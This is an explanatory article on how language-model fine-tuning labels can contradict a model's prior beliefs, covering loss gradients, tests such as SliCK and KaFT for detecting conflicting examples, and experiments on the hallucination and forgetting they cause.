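# Fine-tuning data that contradicts what a language model believes: removing, relabelling or reweighting it

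## Why a fine-tuning answer can clash with what a model believes

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more, according to Lambert's 2026 lecture slides, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The model absorbs many facts this way because facts help with prediction. The result, called a base model, only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as Yoav Goldberg points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

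Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model to respond to questions and instructions. Developers pair each question or instruction with an answer, called its label, and train the model to reproduce that answer. Labels come from human annotators, databases and, very often, another language model. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an introductory account, describes SFT as no different from pretraining.

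A pretrained model already gives answers to many of the questions in the fine-tuning data, and some of those answers differ from the labels. "The model's belief" is shorthand for the answer a model gives consistently before fine-tuning, whether or not that answer is true. A label-knowledge conflict is a mismatch between a label and what the model knew or believed beforehand.

### The loss, and where it pushes

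The standard loss in fine-tuning is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as cross-entropy. For a question x and a label made of tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To compute the loss, we take the logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the label, given the question and the label's earlier tokens, then add up these logarithms and flip the sign. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.37 on each token of the label.

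For a single token, the loss is 0.105 if the model already gives the label's token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

Training acts through the gradient, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the model's numbers change. Just before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit and written z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The loss on the label's token y is therefore −z_y plus the logarithm of that total, and differentiating gives

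$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the label's logit up with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the label, and pushes each rival token's logit down with strength equal to that rival's own probability. The upward push is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, about ten times as strong. In this sense, NLL "strongly emphasizes low-probability tokens", as Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. The loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the push on the logit never exceeds 1.

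How many training answers a model considers unlikely depends heavily on the subject. Li and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to the training answers before fine-tuning. For mathematics it was 0.81 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 with LLaMA-3.1-8B. For medical reasoning it was around 0.5, and for puzzles about letters drawn in keyboard characters, around 0.01.

*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls low label probabilities inherently ambiguous because the model may lack a piece of valid knowledge, or the label may conflict with something it has already learned. NLL pushes the label's logit up equally in both situations. Suppose the label's probability p is 0.01. One model puts the other 0.99 on a single rival token, while another spreads it over 99 tokens at 0.01 each. In both models, the loss is 4.6 and the upward push on the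 label's logit is 0.99. The downward push falls on one token in the first model and is divided among 99 in the second. In either case, the rivals' total probability must fall as the label's rises, because, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains, the probabilities have to sum to one.

A second number separates these two models. Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

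$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v) \log P(v)$$

Suppose two models each give the label's token a probability of 1 per cent. One gives the remaining 99 per cent to a single rival, and the other spreads it evenly over 99 tokens. The entropy is 0.056 nats for the first model and 4.6 for the second. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a token a "confident conflict" when the model finds it improbable and is nearly certain of another, as in the first case. They argue that these tokens produce very large gradients and cause most of the damage to a model's general abilities. The gradient on the logits is only about 40 per cent larger in the first case, with a length of 1.40 against 0.995. Experiments are needed to show how much further the two cases diverge deeper in the network.

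### Five situations behind one loss

Toledo District is in Belize, and the correct answer to "What is the capital of Toledo District?" is Punta Gorda. Different combinations of the label for this question and the answers the model gave before fine-tuning cover every case that someone cleaning a fine-tuning set has to tell apart.

| Situation | Label | Model's answers before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
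| True label, no settled answer | Punta Gorda | A different town each time |
| True label, contrary belief | Punta Gorda | Belmopan, every time |
| False label, model right | Belmopan | Punta Gorda, every time |
| Both false | Belmopan | Dangriga, every time |
| Wording only | The town of Punta Gorda | Punta Gorda, every time |

The question comes from the data of Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, but the rows are constructed. The model they studied, Google's PaLM 2-S, sometimes answered Belmopan, the national capital, and sometimes Punta Gorda. Their data also contain a clear case where the label is true but the model had no settled answer. When asked where Benedict is located, the model gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas as answers, while the label was Hubbard County.

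Gekhman and colleagues call an example Unknown if the model never produces the correct answer under repeated prompting, and 36 per cent of their question set was Unknown. This definition doesn't depend on which wrong answers the model gives, so the model may be making scattered guesses, as with Benedict, or it may hold a contrary belief, meaning that it confidently gives an answer different from the label. Experiments on Unknown examples usually mix the two kinds.

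The wording row can produce considerable loss even when the model's answer and the label agree on the fact. The model assigns high probability to "Punta", but the label begins with "The". The town's name is easy to predict after the label's opening words, so the loss comes from tokens that carry no factual content. Diao and colleagues illustrate their confident conflicts with a similar example, in which the model would output "ball" but the label is "truncated icosahedron". Goldberg considered the general complaint that supervised training penalises a model for phrasing a valid answer differently, and found it unconvincing because such training works so well in practice.

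Entropy can identify when a model has no settled answer, but not whether a confident model is right, because a model that is sure the answer is Belmopan and one that is sure it is Punta Gorda can have the same entropy. Deciding whether the label or the model is wrong requires evidence independent of both.

### The guessing conjecture

Between 2021 and 2023, three people argued that fine-tuning a model on a true label can do harm if the model did not already know it was true.

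Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, started from the gap between a demonstrator and the model that copies the demonstrator. ("Behaviour cloning" means training on demonstrations, and SFT is an instance of it.) A person who knows a subject well seldom stops to ask for information. A model that copies this person will ask just as seldom, but without the knowledge that made asking unnecessary. Gao put the consequence in one line of probability:

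$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here x is what the demonstrator does and h is the information that only the demonstrator had. Sampling from the left-hand side is the same as drawing an h from the model's own prior and then acting as if the model had observed it. The output is therefore a guess stated as confidently as knowledge. Gao stressed that nothing in the output marks the invented part. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to act as if it knew less, which Gao thought less dangerous but still misleading about what the model can do.

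John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this problem in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. If a model is trained to answer "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi", and that fact is already in its graph, it learns to report facts from the graph. If it is trained to name the spin-off film about Han Solo when "Solo" is missing from the graph, it learns to give answers that the graph doesn't contain. Incorrect labels could have the opposite effect and teach a model to withhold facts that are in its graph. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model trains on the output of a larger one, whose graph contains more facts.

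Goldberg's essay, written the same month he was thinking through Schulman's talk, describes two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise the question and its answer, which does no harm and little good. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. He wrote that this argument "provably holds", which is too strong. At most, it proves that if a model generalises from answers it could not have known, it learns to guess. Whether it generalises or just memorises is an empirical question.

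One reader of the essay objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models hallucinated (made up facts) less after SFT than the base models did. Another replied that the paper's comparison pooled models of different sizes. The InstructGPT result does not really test the conjecture, because it compares fine-tuned models with base models and does not separate labels that matched the model's existing knowledge from labels that did not. A better objection was that Schulman's picture treats the graph as fixed while the model learns to read from it, but ordinary fine-tuning can change the weights that store facts. In that case "Solo" might become one more fact in the graph, as it would have in pretraining.

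Gekhman and colleagues later found that errors do rise as a model learns Unknown examples. The cause is less settled. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the effect to interference between similar facts, not to a learned habit of guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) attributes the persistence of confident errors in general to scoring rules that reward a guess over "I don't know".

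### The risk of training only on what the model believes

Training only on answers the model already gives would avoid the possible dangers of surprising labels, but it can reinforce the model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly gives "Belmopan" a probability of 0.9 and someone makes that the label. The loss is only 0.105, but the push of 0.1 still goes towards the mistake.

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem years earlier. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. A network that trains on its own wrong predictions grows more confident in them and then becomes harder to change, which they call confirmation bias.

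In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, going from 0.573 to 0.567. Its confidence rose, but its accuracy on the 20% of questions where it was most confident fell from 0.867 to 0.800.

Confidence need not rise if the labels are exact random samples from the model's own distribution. Each token then appears as the label as often as the model predicts, so the updates cancel on average. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the rise they saw to their training loop, which fitted each sampled answer twice. But updates that cancel on average don't correct the model's mistakes. Discarding every example that contradicts the model has a milder form of the same drawback, because it need not reinforce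 mistakes but does remove the labels that could have fixed them.

### The options and the two tests

Someone who finds a contradicting example in a fine-tuning set can do four things with it.

- Remove it, and train on the rest.
- Replace its label, either with an abstention such as "I don't know" or with the model's own prediction, which is known as self-labelling.
- Reweight it, so that the label stays but the whole example, or its most surprising tokens, counts for less in the loss.
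- Keep it at full weight and add safeguards against side effects, for instance by freezing some of the model's weights or by penalising drift from an earlier copy of the model, both of which Kaplan and colleagues tried.

Accuracy on the training questions is a poor way to choose among these methods, because a model can memorise false labels as well as true ones. A better test is factual reliability, which means that the model still correctly answers the questions it could answer before, and declines to answer when it has nothing to go on. Factual forgetting occurs when the model fails a question that it answered correctly before fine-tuning.

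The other is transfer, the effect of fine-tuning on questions, subjects or tasks that were not in the training data. In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on medical questions, then tested them on three sets of questions increasingly unlike the training data: held-out questions from the same dataset, medical questions from a different benchmark, and that benchmark's questions about other subjects.

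## How to test whether an example contradicts the model

Every test here compares a label with the answers a model gives before fine-tuning. The tests differ mainly in how many answers they collect and whether the model writes its answers or picks them from a list. A result holds only for the model tested, so switching to another model, or to a later version of the same one, means running the test again.

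### SliCK: sampling many short answers

Gekhman and colleagues designed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) for short factual questions and for base models, which need to see a few solved questions before they answer in the right format. The procedure takes each example through four steps.

1. Build ten prompts, each with four solved questions chosen at random. The solved questions should have the same form as the one under test, so "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" follows four questions about other people's occupations.
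2. For each prompt, record the greedy answer, which is what the model produces when it always takes the most probable next token (a temperature of 0).
3. For each prompt, also sample 16 answers at a temperature of 0.5, drawing every token from the 40 most probable. At this temperature the answers vary, but less than the model's raw probabilities would make them.
4. Compare all 170 answers with the label, and work out the share of matches separately for the 10 greedy answers and the 160 sampled ones.

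The two shares, which Gekhman and colleagues write as P_Correct at T = 0 and at T > 0, determine the category.

| Category | Greedy answers that match the label | Sampled answers that match the label |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 | Any number |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least 1 of 160 |
| Unknown | None | None |

Suppose no greedy answer is right and 3 of the 160 samples are. The greedy share is 0 and the sampled share is 3/160, or about 0.019, so the example is WeaklyKnown. In one real case, the question was what work Scott McGrew does, and the label was "journalist". The model's greedy answers included film director and actor, and "journalist" appeared only among the samples.

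The boundary between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is noisy. If the model has a 3 in 160 chance of giving the label on each draw, a second set of 160 samples will miss it completely about 5 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 in 200, this rises to 45 per cent. The real figures are probably higher, because correct answers tend to cluster under particular prompts and a second run would use different ones. "Unknown" therefore means the model rarely or never gives the answer.

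Gekhman and colleagues tested the categories by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on various mixtures and measuring its accuracy on test questions from each category. The training and test sets had no subjects or answers in common, so the model could not have learned the test answers from the training data. Accuracy on Unknown questions never exceeded 3.2 per cent. With training stopped at the best point, accuracy was 95 to 99 per cent on HighlyKnown questions, 53 to 70 per cent on MaybeKnown and 6 to 14 per cent on WeaklyKnown. The categories therefore predict how accurately the model will answer after fine-tuning. They don't prove that an Unknown fact is entirely absent from the model, since a fact it cannot produce before fine-tuning may be just as hard to produce afterwards.

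The matching step can reject correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the label exactly, then read 100 of the answers that failed. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the label, and four were more or less specific than the label. A model that always writes "the town of Punta Gorda" would fail all 170 comparisons with "Punta Gorda", although the four solved questions make this less likely by showing the expected format.

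The Unknown category includes both examples where the model guesses and examples where it holds a contrary belief. Counting how often the most common wrong answer appears in the 170 answers already collected can separate the two. If one wrong answer dominates across all ten prompts, that is good evidence of a contrary belief.

### Multiple-choice probes

When the model only has to name a letter, nobody has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Ren and colleagues used a probe of this kind that needs very little compute. They put five solved questions before each test question and recorded the model's choice once. Because the selection and order of the solved questions can change the reply, they accepted the choice as the model's knowledge only when the model's confidence exceeded 0.5.

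A choice that passes the 0.5 cut-off is more probable than all the other options combined, so a wrong choice that passes is more likely to reflect a contrary belief than a guess. But one prompt cannot rule out a habit of choosing a certain letter. A model that tends to choose A will look confident in whichever answer is listed there.

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, dealt with this by shuffling the options. (KaFT stands for knowledge-aware fine-tuning, a reweighting method that uses the resulting scores.) They showed the model three solved questions and then the question under test, with its options in ten different orders. For each order they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. The score is the share of the 100 answers that agree with the label:

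$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{10 \times 10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\left[r_{jk} = a\right]$$

Here r_jk is the k-th answer under the j-th order, a is the label, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Zhong and colleagues call this a conflict score, which is confusing because a high score means little conflict.

A model that guesses at random among four options picks the labelled option a quarter of the time, so a score near 0.25 suggests guessing. Over 100 independent guesses, its score will usually fall between about 0.17 and 0.33, and it has practically no chance of scoring 0. A score near 0 suggests a contrary belief, because the model has to consistently avoid the labelled option even as that option's position in the list changes.

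A model that always answers A will also average 0.25, because the labelled option is at A in a quarter of all orders. With only ten random orders, however, there is a 5.6 per cent chance that the labelled option is never at A, in which case the model scores 0 despite having no belief about the question. Using 8 or 12 orders, with the labelled option in each position equally often, prevents this.

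A model can also score low on the labelled option without consistently choosing any one alternative. Suppose two questions both score 0.02. On the first, the model chose the same wrong drug 95 times out of 100, and on the second it divided its choices almost evenly among three wrong drugs. Only the first result shows a contrary belief in any useful sense. To tell the two apart, we have to translate the letters back into the options they stood for and count how often the model chose each option.

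Zhong and colleagues sorted the training questions by score and divided them into four equal groups, from "right" down to "wrong", instead of setting a cut-off. This is convenient for training, but the size of the "wrong" group doesn't show how many examples contradict the model. Even if the model answered nearly every question correctly, a quarter of the questions would still be in that group.

The detector was tested by measuring how much fine-tuning on its selections damaged a model. Several versions of the detector each picked a "wrong" quarter of the training questions in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. LLaMA3-8B was then fine-tuned on each quarter alone, and its accuracy was averaged over six medical benchmarks.

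| How the "wrong" quarter was chosen | Average accuracy after training on it (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.38 |
| One greedy answer, one order | 49.00 |
| Several samples, one order | 38.96 |
| Greedy answers, ten orders | 30.15 |
| Ten samples for each of ten orders | 27.16 |

Lower accuracy counts as better detection here, and shuffling clearly mattered more than sampling. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single greedy answer, though, which scores every question 0 or 1. It cannot rank the failures, so the quarter it selects is an arbitrary slice of them. Zhong and colleagues attribute this version to Ren and colleagues but describe it without the 0.5 cut-off. The criterion is also partly circular, because it assumes that the examples most in conflict do the most harm, which is one of the things a detector should help establish.

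### Testing for confident errors

A more direct way to look for contrary beliefs is to require confidence in the wrong answer. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, studied "incomplete learning", in which a model still fails on some of its own training examples after fine-tuning. One of the causes they looked for was conflict with the base model. They gave the base model each training question in multiple-choice form, took its preferred answer ŷ, and flagged the example if

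$$P(\hat{y} \mid x) > T \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y} \neq y_{\text{label}}$$

where T is a threshold chosen in advance. With T at 0.8, say, a model that gives Belmopan 0.85 and Punta Gorda 0.10 triggers the flag. A model that divides its probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 among four towns does not, whichever one the label names.

Across four question sets and four models from the Qwen and LLaMA2 families, Xue and colleagues found conflict rates from 9.3 per cent (Qwen 14B on commonsense questions) to 15.2 per cent (LLaMA2 7B on medical ones). These rates depend on T. They can't be compared with the 36 per cent of examples that SliCK classed as Unknown, because that figure includes facts on which the model has no opinion. The test also has the letter problem if it uses only one order of options. Averaging each option's probability over several orders before applying the threshold would fix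 that.

In a separate test for missing knowledge, Xue and colleagues counted a fact as missing if fewer than 20 per cent of ten attempts were right and the most confident of five attempts was right less than 10 per cent of the time. A model that answers "Belmopan" on every attempt also meets both conditions. Anyone who wants to separate missing facts from contrary beliefs should therefore run the confident-error test first and remove the examples it finds.

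### P(True): having the model grade the label

All the tests so far use the answer the model gives. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022 so that models could evaluate their own answers, measures whether the model accepts a proposed answer. The prompt contains a question, such as "Where is Paris?", a proposed answer, such as "France", and two choices, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability that the model assigns to True. To test a fine-tuning example, we use its label as the proposed answer and treat a low score as a sign of conflict.

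P(True) takes one run of the model, and paraphrases cause less trouble because the method doesn't rely on string matching. Gekhman and colleagues compared it with SliCK by trying every possible threshold. When both methods marked a similar share of test questions as Unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of those marked by P(True). This means P(True) more often flagged facts the model could produce. They called the analysis preliminary, and it covers one model and one dataset.

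A low P(True) also doesn't show what the model believes instead. It could come from a firm belief that the answer is Belmopan or from general doubt about small towns in Belize. Scoring the model's top answer the same way would help tell these apart, since a contrary belief should give the label a low score and the model's answer a high one.

### Cost, prompts and long answers

SliCK requires the model to generate 170 answers per example, which came to more than 15 million for Gekhman and colleagues' full dataset. KaFT's score requires 100 answers per example, or about a million for the 10,178 training questions in MedQA. Ren and colleagues' probe, the confident-error test and P(True) each need one model run per example.

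Much of KaFT's computation is avoidable. Ten greedy answers, one for each order of the options, selected a quarter of the data that was almost as damaging as the quarter selected with all 100 answers. Because the answer is a single letter, someone with access to the model's probabilities can also read them directly instead of estimating them from samples.

Varying the prompt is more important. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of solved questions in the prompt changed the model's answers even when all of them had the same form as the test question. They labelled the capital of Toledo District MaybeKnown because the model's answer changed in this way. When they used fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model could answer more of the questions they had labelled Unknown. If compute is limited, sampling a few answers from each of many prompts is better than sampling many answers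 from one.

Long answers are a problem for every method. Gekhman and colleagues left them to future work because SliCK needs a reliable way to compare a sampled answer with the label. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) replaced exact matching with a language model that judges whether an answer agrees with the reference, and a similar judge could be used for answers of a sentence or two. A paragraph may contain ten facts, of which the model knows nine. A single verdict would hide this, so it makes more sense to split the paragraph into separate claims and test each one. Xue and colleagues did something similar to look for missing knowledge, using software that extracts subject, relation and object from a text.

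For their other tests, they turned written responses into multiple-choice questions, with the original response as the correct option and plausible but false alternatives. In their example, which asks what deep learning is, one false option is "a rule-based system". A model can eliminate that without being able to write the correct definition. The choice of false options matters even more when the aim is to find contrary beliefs. If the model believes that the capital is Belmopan and Belmopan isn't on the list, it may well pick Punta Gorda, the training example's answer, and the test will miss the conflict. *Inside-Out* drew its wrong candidates from the model's own sampled answers because randomly chosen ones are often too easy to reject. Sampling the false options this way here also puts the model's belief on the list.

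### Facts that a model holds but rarely produces

Work from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on whether "Unknown" is an accurate name. *Inside-Out* tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. They scored the answers in three ways, using the model's output probabilities, P(True), and a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On average, the classifier found 40 per cent more knowledge than the better of the two measures based on the model's output. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B to 57 per cent for Gemma-2-9B.

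For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9 per cent, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. SliCK uses far fewer samples, so it would almost certainly have classed these questions as Unknown.

The proportion may be much larger for the strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but can't recall. It tests storage by having the model complete a statement in a context like the one in which the fact probably appeared in pretraining. It tests recall with direct questions, with and without time to reason, and recognition with multiple-choice questions. The tests covered 2,150 facts, with ten questions for each. Frontier models including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, so most of their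 factual errors must be failures of recall. The models recalled some facts only after reasoning, which SliCK's short-answer prompts don't allow.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes an easier check that needs no access to the model's internals. The check supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue. For the question about where Benedict is located, the answer would start with the opening letters of "Hubbard County". A first token can make the rest of the answer easy to guess, so the study compares the correct first token with incorrect ones that begin the same type of answer and are about equally probable beforehand.

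Someone cleaning a dataset could run this check on the Unknown examples alone, to separate facts the model can complete with a hint from facts it shows no sign of knowing. It is less clear what to do with each group, because Gekhman and colleagues' findings are about SliCK's Unknown category as a whole, which includes both.

### Deciding whether the label or the model is right

P_Correct is a slightly misleading name, since it measures agreement with the label. A model that always contradicts a false label gets a P_Correct of 0. The five situations from the previous section show how little the tests can distinguish. The table assumes four options that include both the label and the model's own answer.

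| Situation | SliCK | KaFT score | Confident-error test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label, no settled answer | WeaklyKnown or Unknown | Near 0.25 | No flag |
| True label, contrary belief | Unknown | Near 0 | Flag |
| False label, model right | Unknown | Near 0 | Flag |
| Both false | Unknown | Near 0 | Flag |
| Wording only | Unknown, if matching is exact | Near 1 | No flag |

The three middle rows are identical, and P(True) would be low in all of them, so more samples or a better threshold won't separate them. (Detecting wrong labels across a whole dataset is a subject of its own, and a later section covers it.)

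An outside check can separate the rows. For a single fact, the check can be a reference work, a maintained database, or a qualified person who answers the question without seeing the label. Xue and colleagues retrieved material from Wikipedia and specialist collections for the examples they had flagged, and they warn that noisy sources or annotations make conflict detection less accurate. They also used language models to judge contradictions between training examples. This is quick, but another language model was probably trained on much of the same text as the one under test and may make the same mistakes.

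Sometimes the check shows that the model's answer and the label are each correct for a different date or country. In one example from Xue and colleagues, a model names a former US president because its pretraining data end before the label's date. In another of their examples, a model answers a privacy question with the European age limit of 16, while the label gives China's limit of 14. Adding the date or country to the question may remove the conflict.

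When the pretraining data are public, researchers can search them for the source of the disagreement. Xue and colleagues compared 35,000 fine-tuning entries with the text used to train OLMo2-7B, an open model. They retrieved the most relevant passages for each entry and had a GPT model judge whether the entry's content appeared in them and whether they contradicted it. The GPT model found no matching content for 19.3 per cent of the entries and a contradiction for 14.5 per cent. Such a search can explain where a belief came from, but a contradiction between two texts doesn't establish which is true, and a failed search doesn't prove that a fact is absent from a corpus of 5 trillion tokens.

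Checking only the flagged examples saves a lot of work, but it misses any false label that matches the model's belief. If the label and the model's answer are both Belmopan, and that is wrong, SliCK still classifies the example as HighlyKnown. Looking up the correct answers for a random sample of the unflagged examples gives an estimate of how many such labels there are.

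## What happens when the contradicting examples are left in

The simplest option is to train on the flagged examples anyway. Removing, relabelling or reweighting them is worthwhile only if it produces a better model than training on them unchanged. Nearly all the evidence comes from Unknown examples with true labels, so it applies more directly to missing knowledge than to contrary beliefs.

### Fifty epochs on PaLM 2-S

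In the experiment that later work builds on, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 short questions covering 12 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's founding city. They varied the share of Unknown examples from none to all while keeping the size of the training set and the mix of relations fixed. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model reproduced every label. The training and test sets did not overlap, so a drop in test accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

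More Unknown examples meant lower test accuracy at every training length, and the gap widened as training went on. With half the examples Unknown, accuracy was 43.0 per cent at the best stopping point, 5 to 10 epochs in, and 38.8 per cent after 50 epochs. With only Unknown examples, it fell from 37.5 to 25.8 per cent. At the natural share of Unknown examples in the question set, roughly a third, the fall was smaller, from 43.5 to 41.8 per cent. (Even the best figures look low because about a third of the test questions were Unknown too.)

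The damage reached facts the model had known very well. In the run with only Unknown examples, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent at the end.

The model also learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others, even though improbable labels produce the largest gradients. At the best stopping point, it had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. This is probably because the Known examples all train the model to reply briefly with a fact it already has, so progress on one helps with the rest, while each Unknown example is a separate fact to memorise.

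After each epoch of each run, Gekhman and colleagues counted how many training examples of each kind the model answered correctly, and fitted a linear regression to the test accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{kn}\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} + \beta_{unk}\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

Here N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has fitted, and |D| is the size of the training set. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the regression accounts for.

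| Test questions | β₀ | β_kn | β_unk | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 relations in the training data | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| Seven relations absent from it | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

The coefficients are in percentage points. If half the training set is Unknown, fitting all of that half should produce a drop of 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4.2 points. That matches the observed fall from 43.0 to 38.8.

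The high R² values call for some caution, because the data points are successive epochs of the same runs and so are far from independent, and because longer training changes the model in other ways besides raising the number of fitted Unknown examples. Better evidence that the Unknown examples lower accuracy comes from a run on HighlyKnown examples alone, in which accuracy fell only slightly, from 40.5 per cent at the best stopping point to 40.0 per cent after 50 epochs.

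Gekhman and colleagues used the seven relations absent from the training data to test whether the damage spreads. They had set aside 12, but dropped five that were too close to the training data, such as place of death when the training questions asked about place of birth. The largest fall on the seven was 6 points, compared with 14 on the trained relations, so training on Unknown answers to "Where is X located?" also harmed answers to questions like "Who founded Y?". They took this as support for the guessing conjecture, since a habit of answering without grounds would affect any kind of question.

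### The same fall in open models

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, 8,000 Unknown facts and four relations. Their main test set contained only HighlyKnown facts, so it directly measured factual forgetting. Within two epochs the model learned the question format and answered 93 per cent of the test questions correctly. As it then learned the Unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, levelling off once it had learned them. Without the Unknown facts in the training data, accuracy did not fall in this way and ended at about 96 per cent.

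A 15-point fall from 93 per cent is a loss of about one correct answer in six. PaLM 2-S lost about one in ten with the same half-and-half mix. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap, but Kaplan and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high and made about 1,000 updates per epoch instead of 48. The larger models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better, ending 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts.

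Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. On MaybeKnown questions, which the 1.5B model had answered correctly under some prompts but not others, it fell from about 64 to 43 per cent. On WeaklyKnown questions, though, training only on HighlyKnown facts cut accuracy from around 16 per cent to 4 or 5, while mixing in Unknown facts kept it at about 14. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on easy facts makes hard-to-recall ones even harder to recall. If so, leaving Unknown examples in has at least one small benefit.

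In the half-and-half mixes of both experiments, each relation had both known and Unknown facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested mixes in which one kind of question had only unknown facts and the other kinds had only known ones. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major subject. They taught the model about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, half for use in fine-tuning and half for testing. They then replaced all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as birth year, with questions about the same attribute for the 1,000 people the model had never encountered.

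For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on birth years was 25.2 per cent after three epochs, compared with 54.9 per cent when all the training facts were known. Averaged over the four attributes, accuracy on the affected attribute was already 52 per cent lower in relative terms after one epoch. It was 81 per cent lower for Qwen3-8B and 74 per cent lower for Qwen2.5-32B, so the larger models were no less affected.

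Part of this gap probably arose because the comparison model had trained on birth-year questions it could answer and the affected model had not. Accuracy on other questions is a cleaner measure of harm, and it fell much less. After one epoch, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 3 per cent of its accuracy on the other three attributes and 7 per cent on real-world questions.

Keeping some known facts of the same type greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. When Dang and colleagues replaced some of the questions about an attribute and kept the rest, accuracy declined slowly until Unknown facts dominated. When they deleted the rest, accuracy dropped sharply even at low replacement rates. The overall share of Unknown examples is therefore a poor warning sign on its own. A dataset that is 5 per cent Unknown could still do harm if that 5 per cent is all it contains about, say, drug dosages.

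### Guessing, capacity or interference

Three explanations of the damage predict different patterns. If training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, the harm should be about the same whatever the facts are about. If the model is running out of room to store facts, the harm should grow with the number of new facts, regardless of topic. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the harm should depend on how similar the new facts are to the old.

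Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the training procedure were the same for both. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them every time.

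Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but by about 4 with a million random identifiers. Replacing the real countries in the labels with invented names or random codes made almost no difference, with falls of 38 to 41 points for name-like places and still about 4 for random identifiers.

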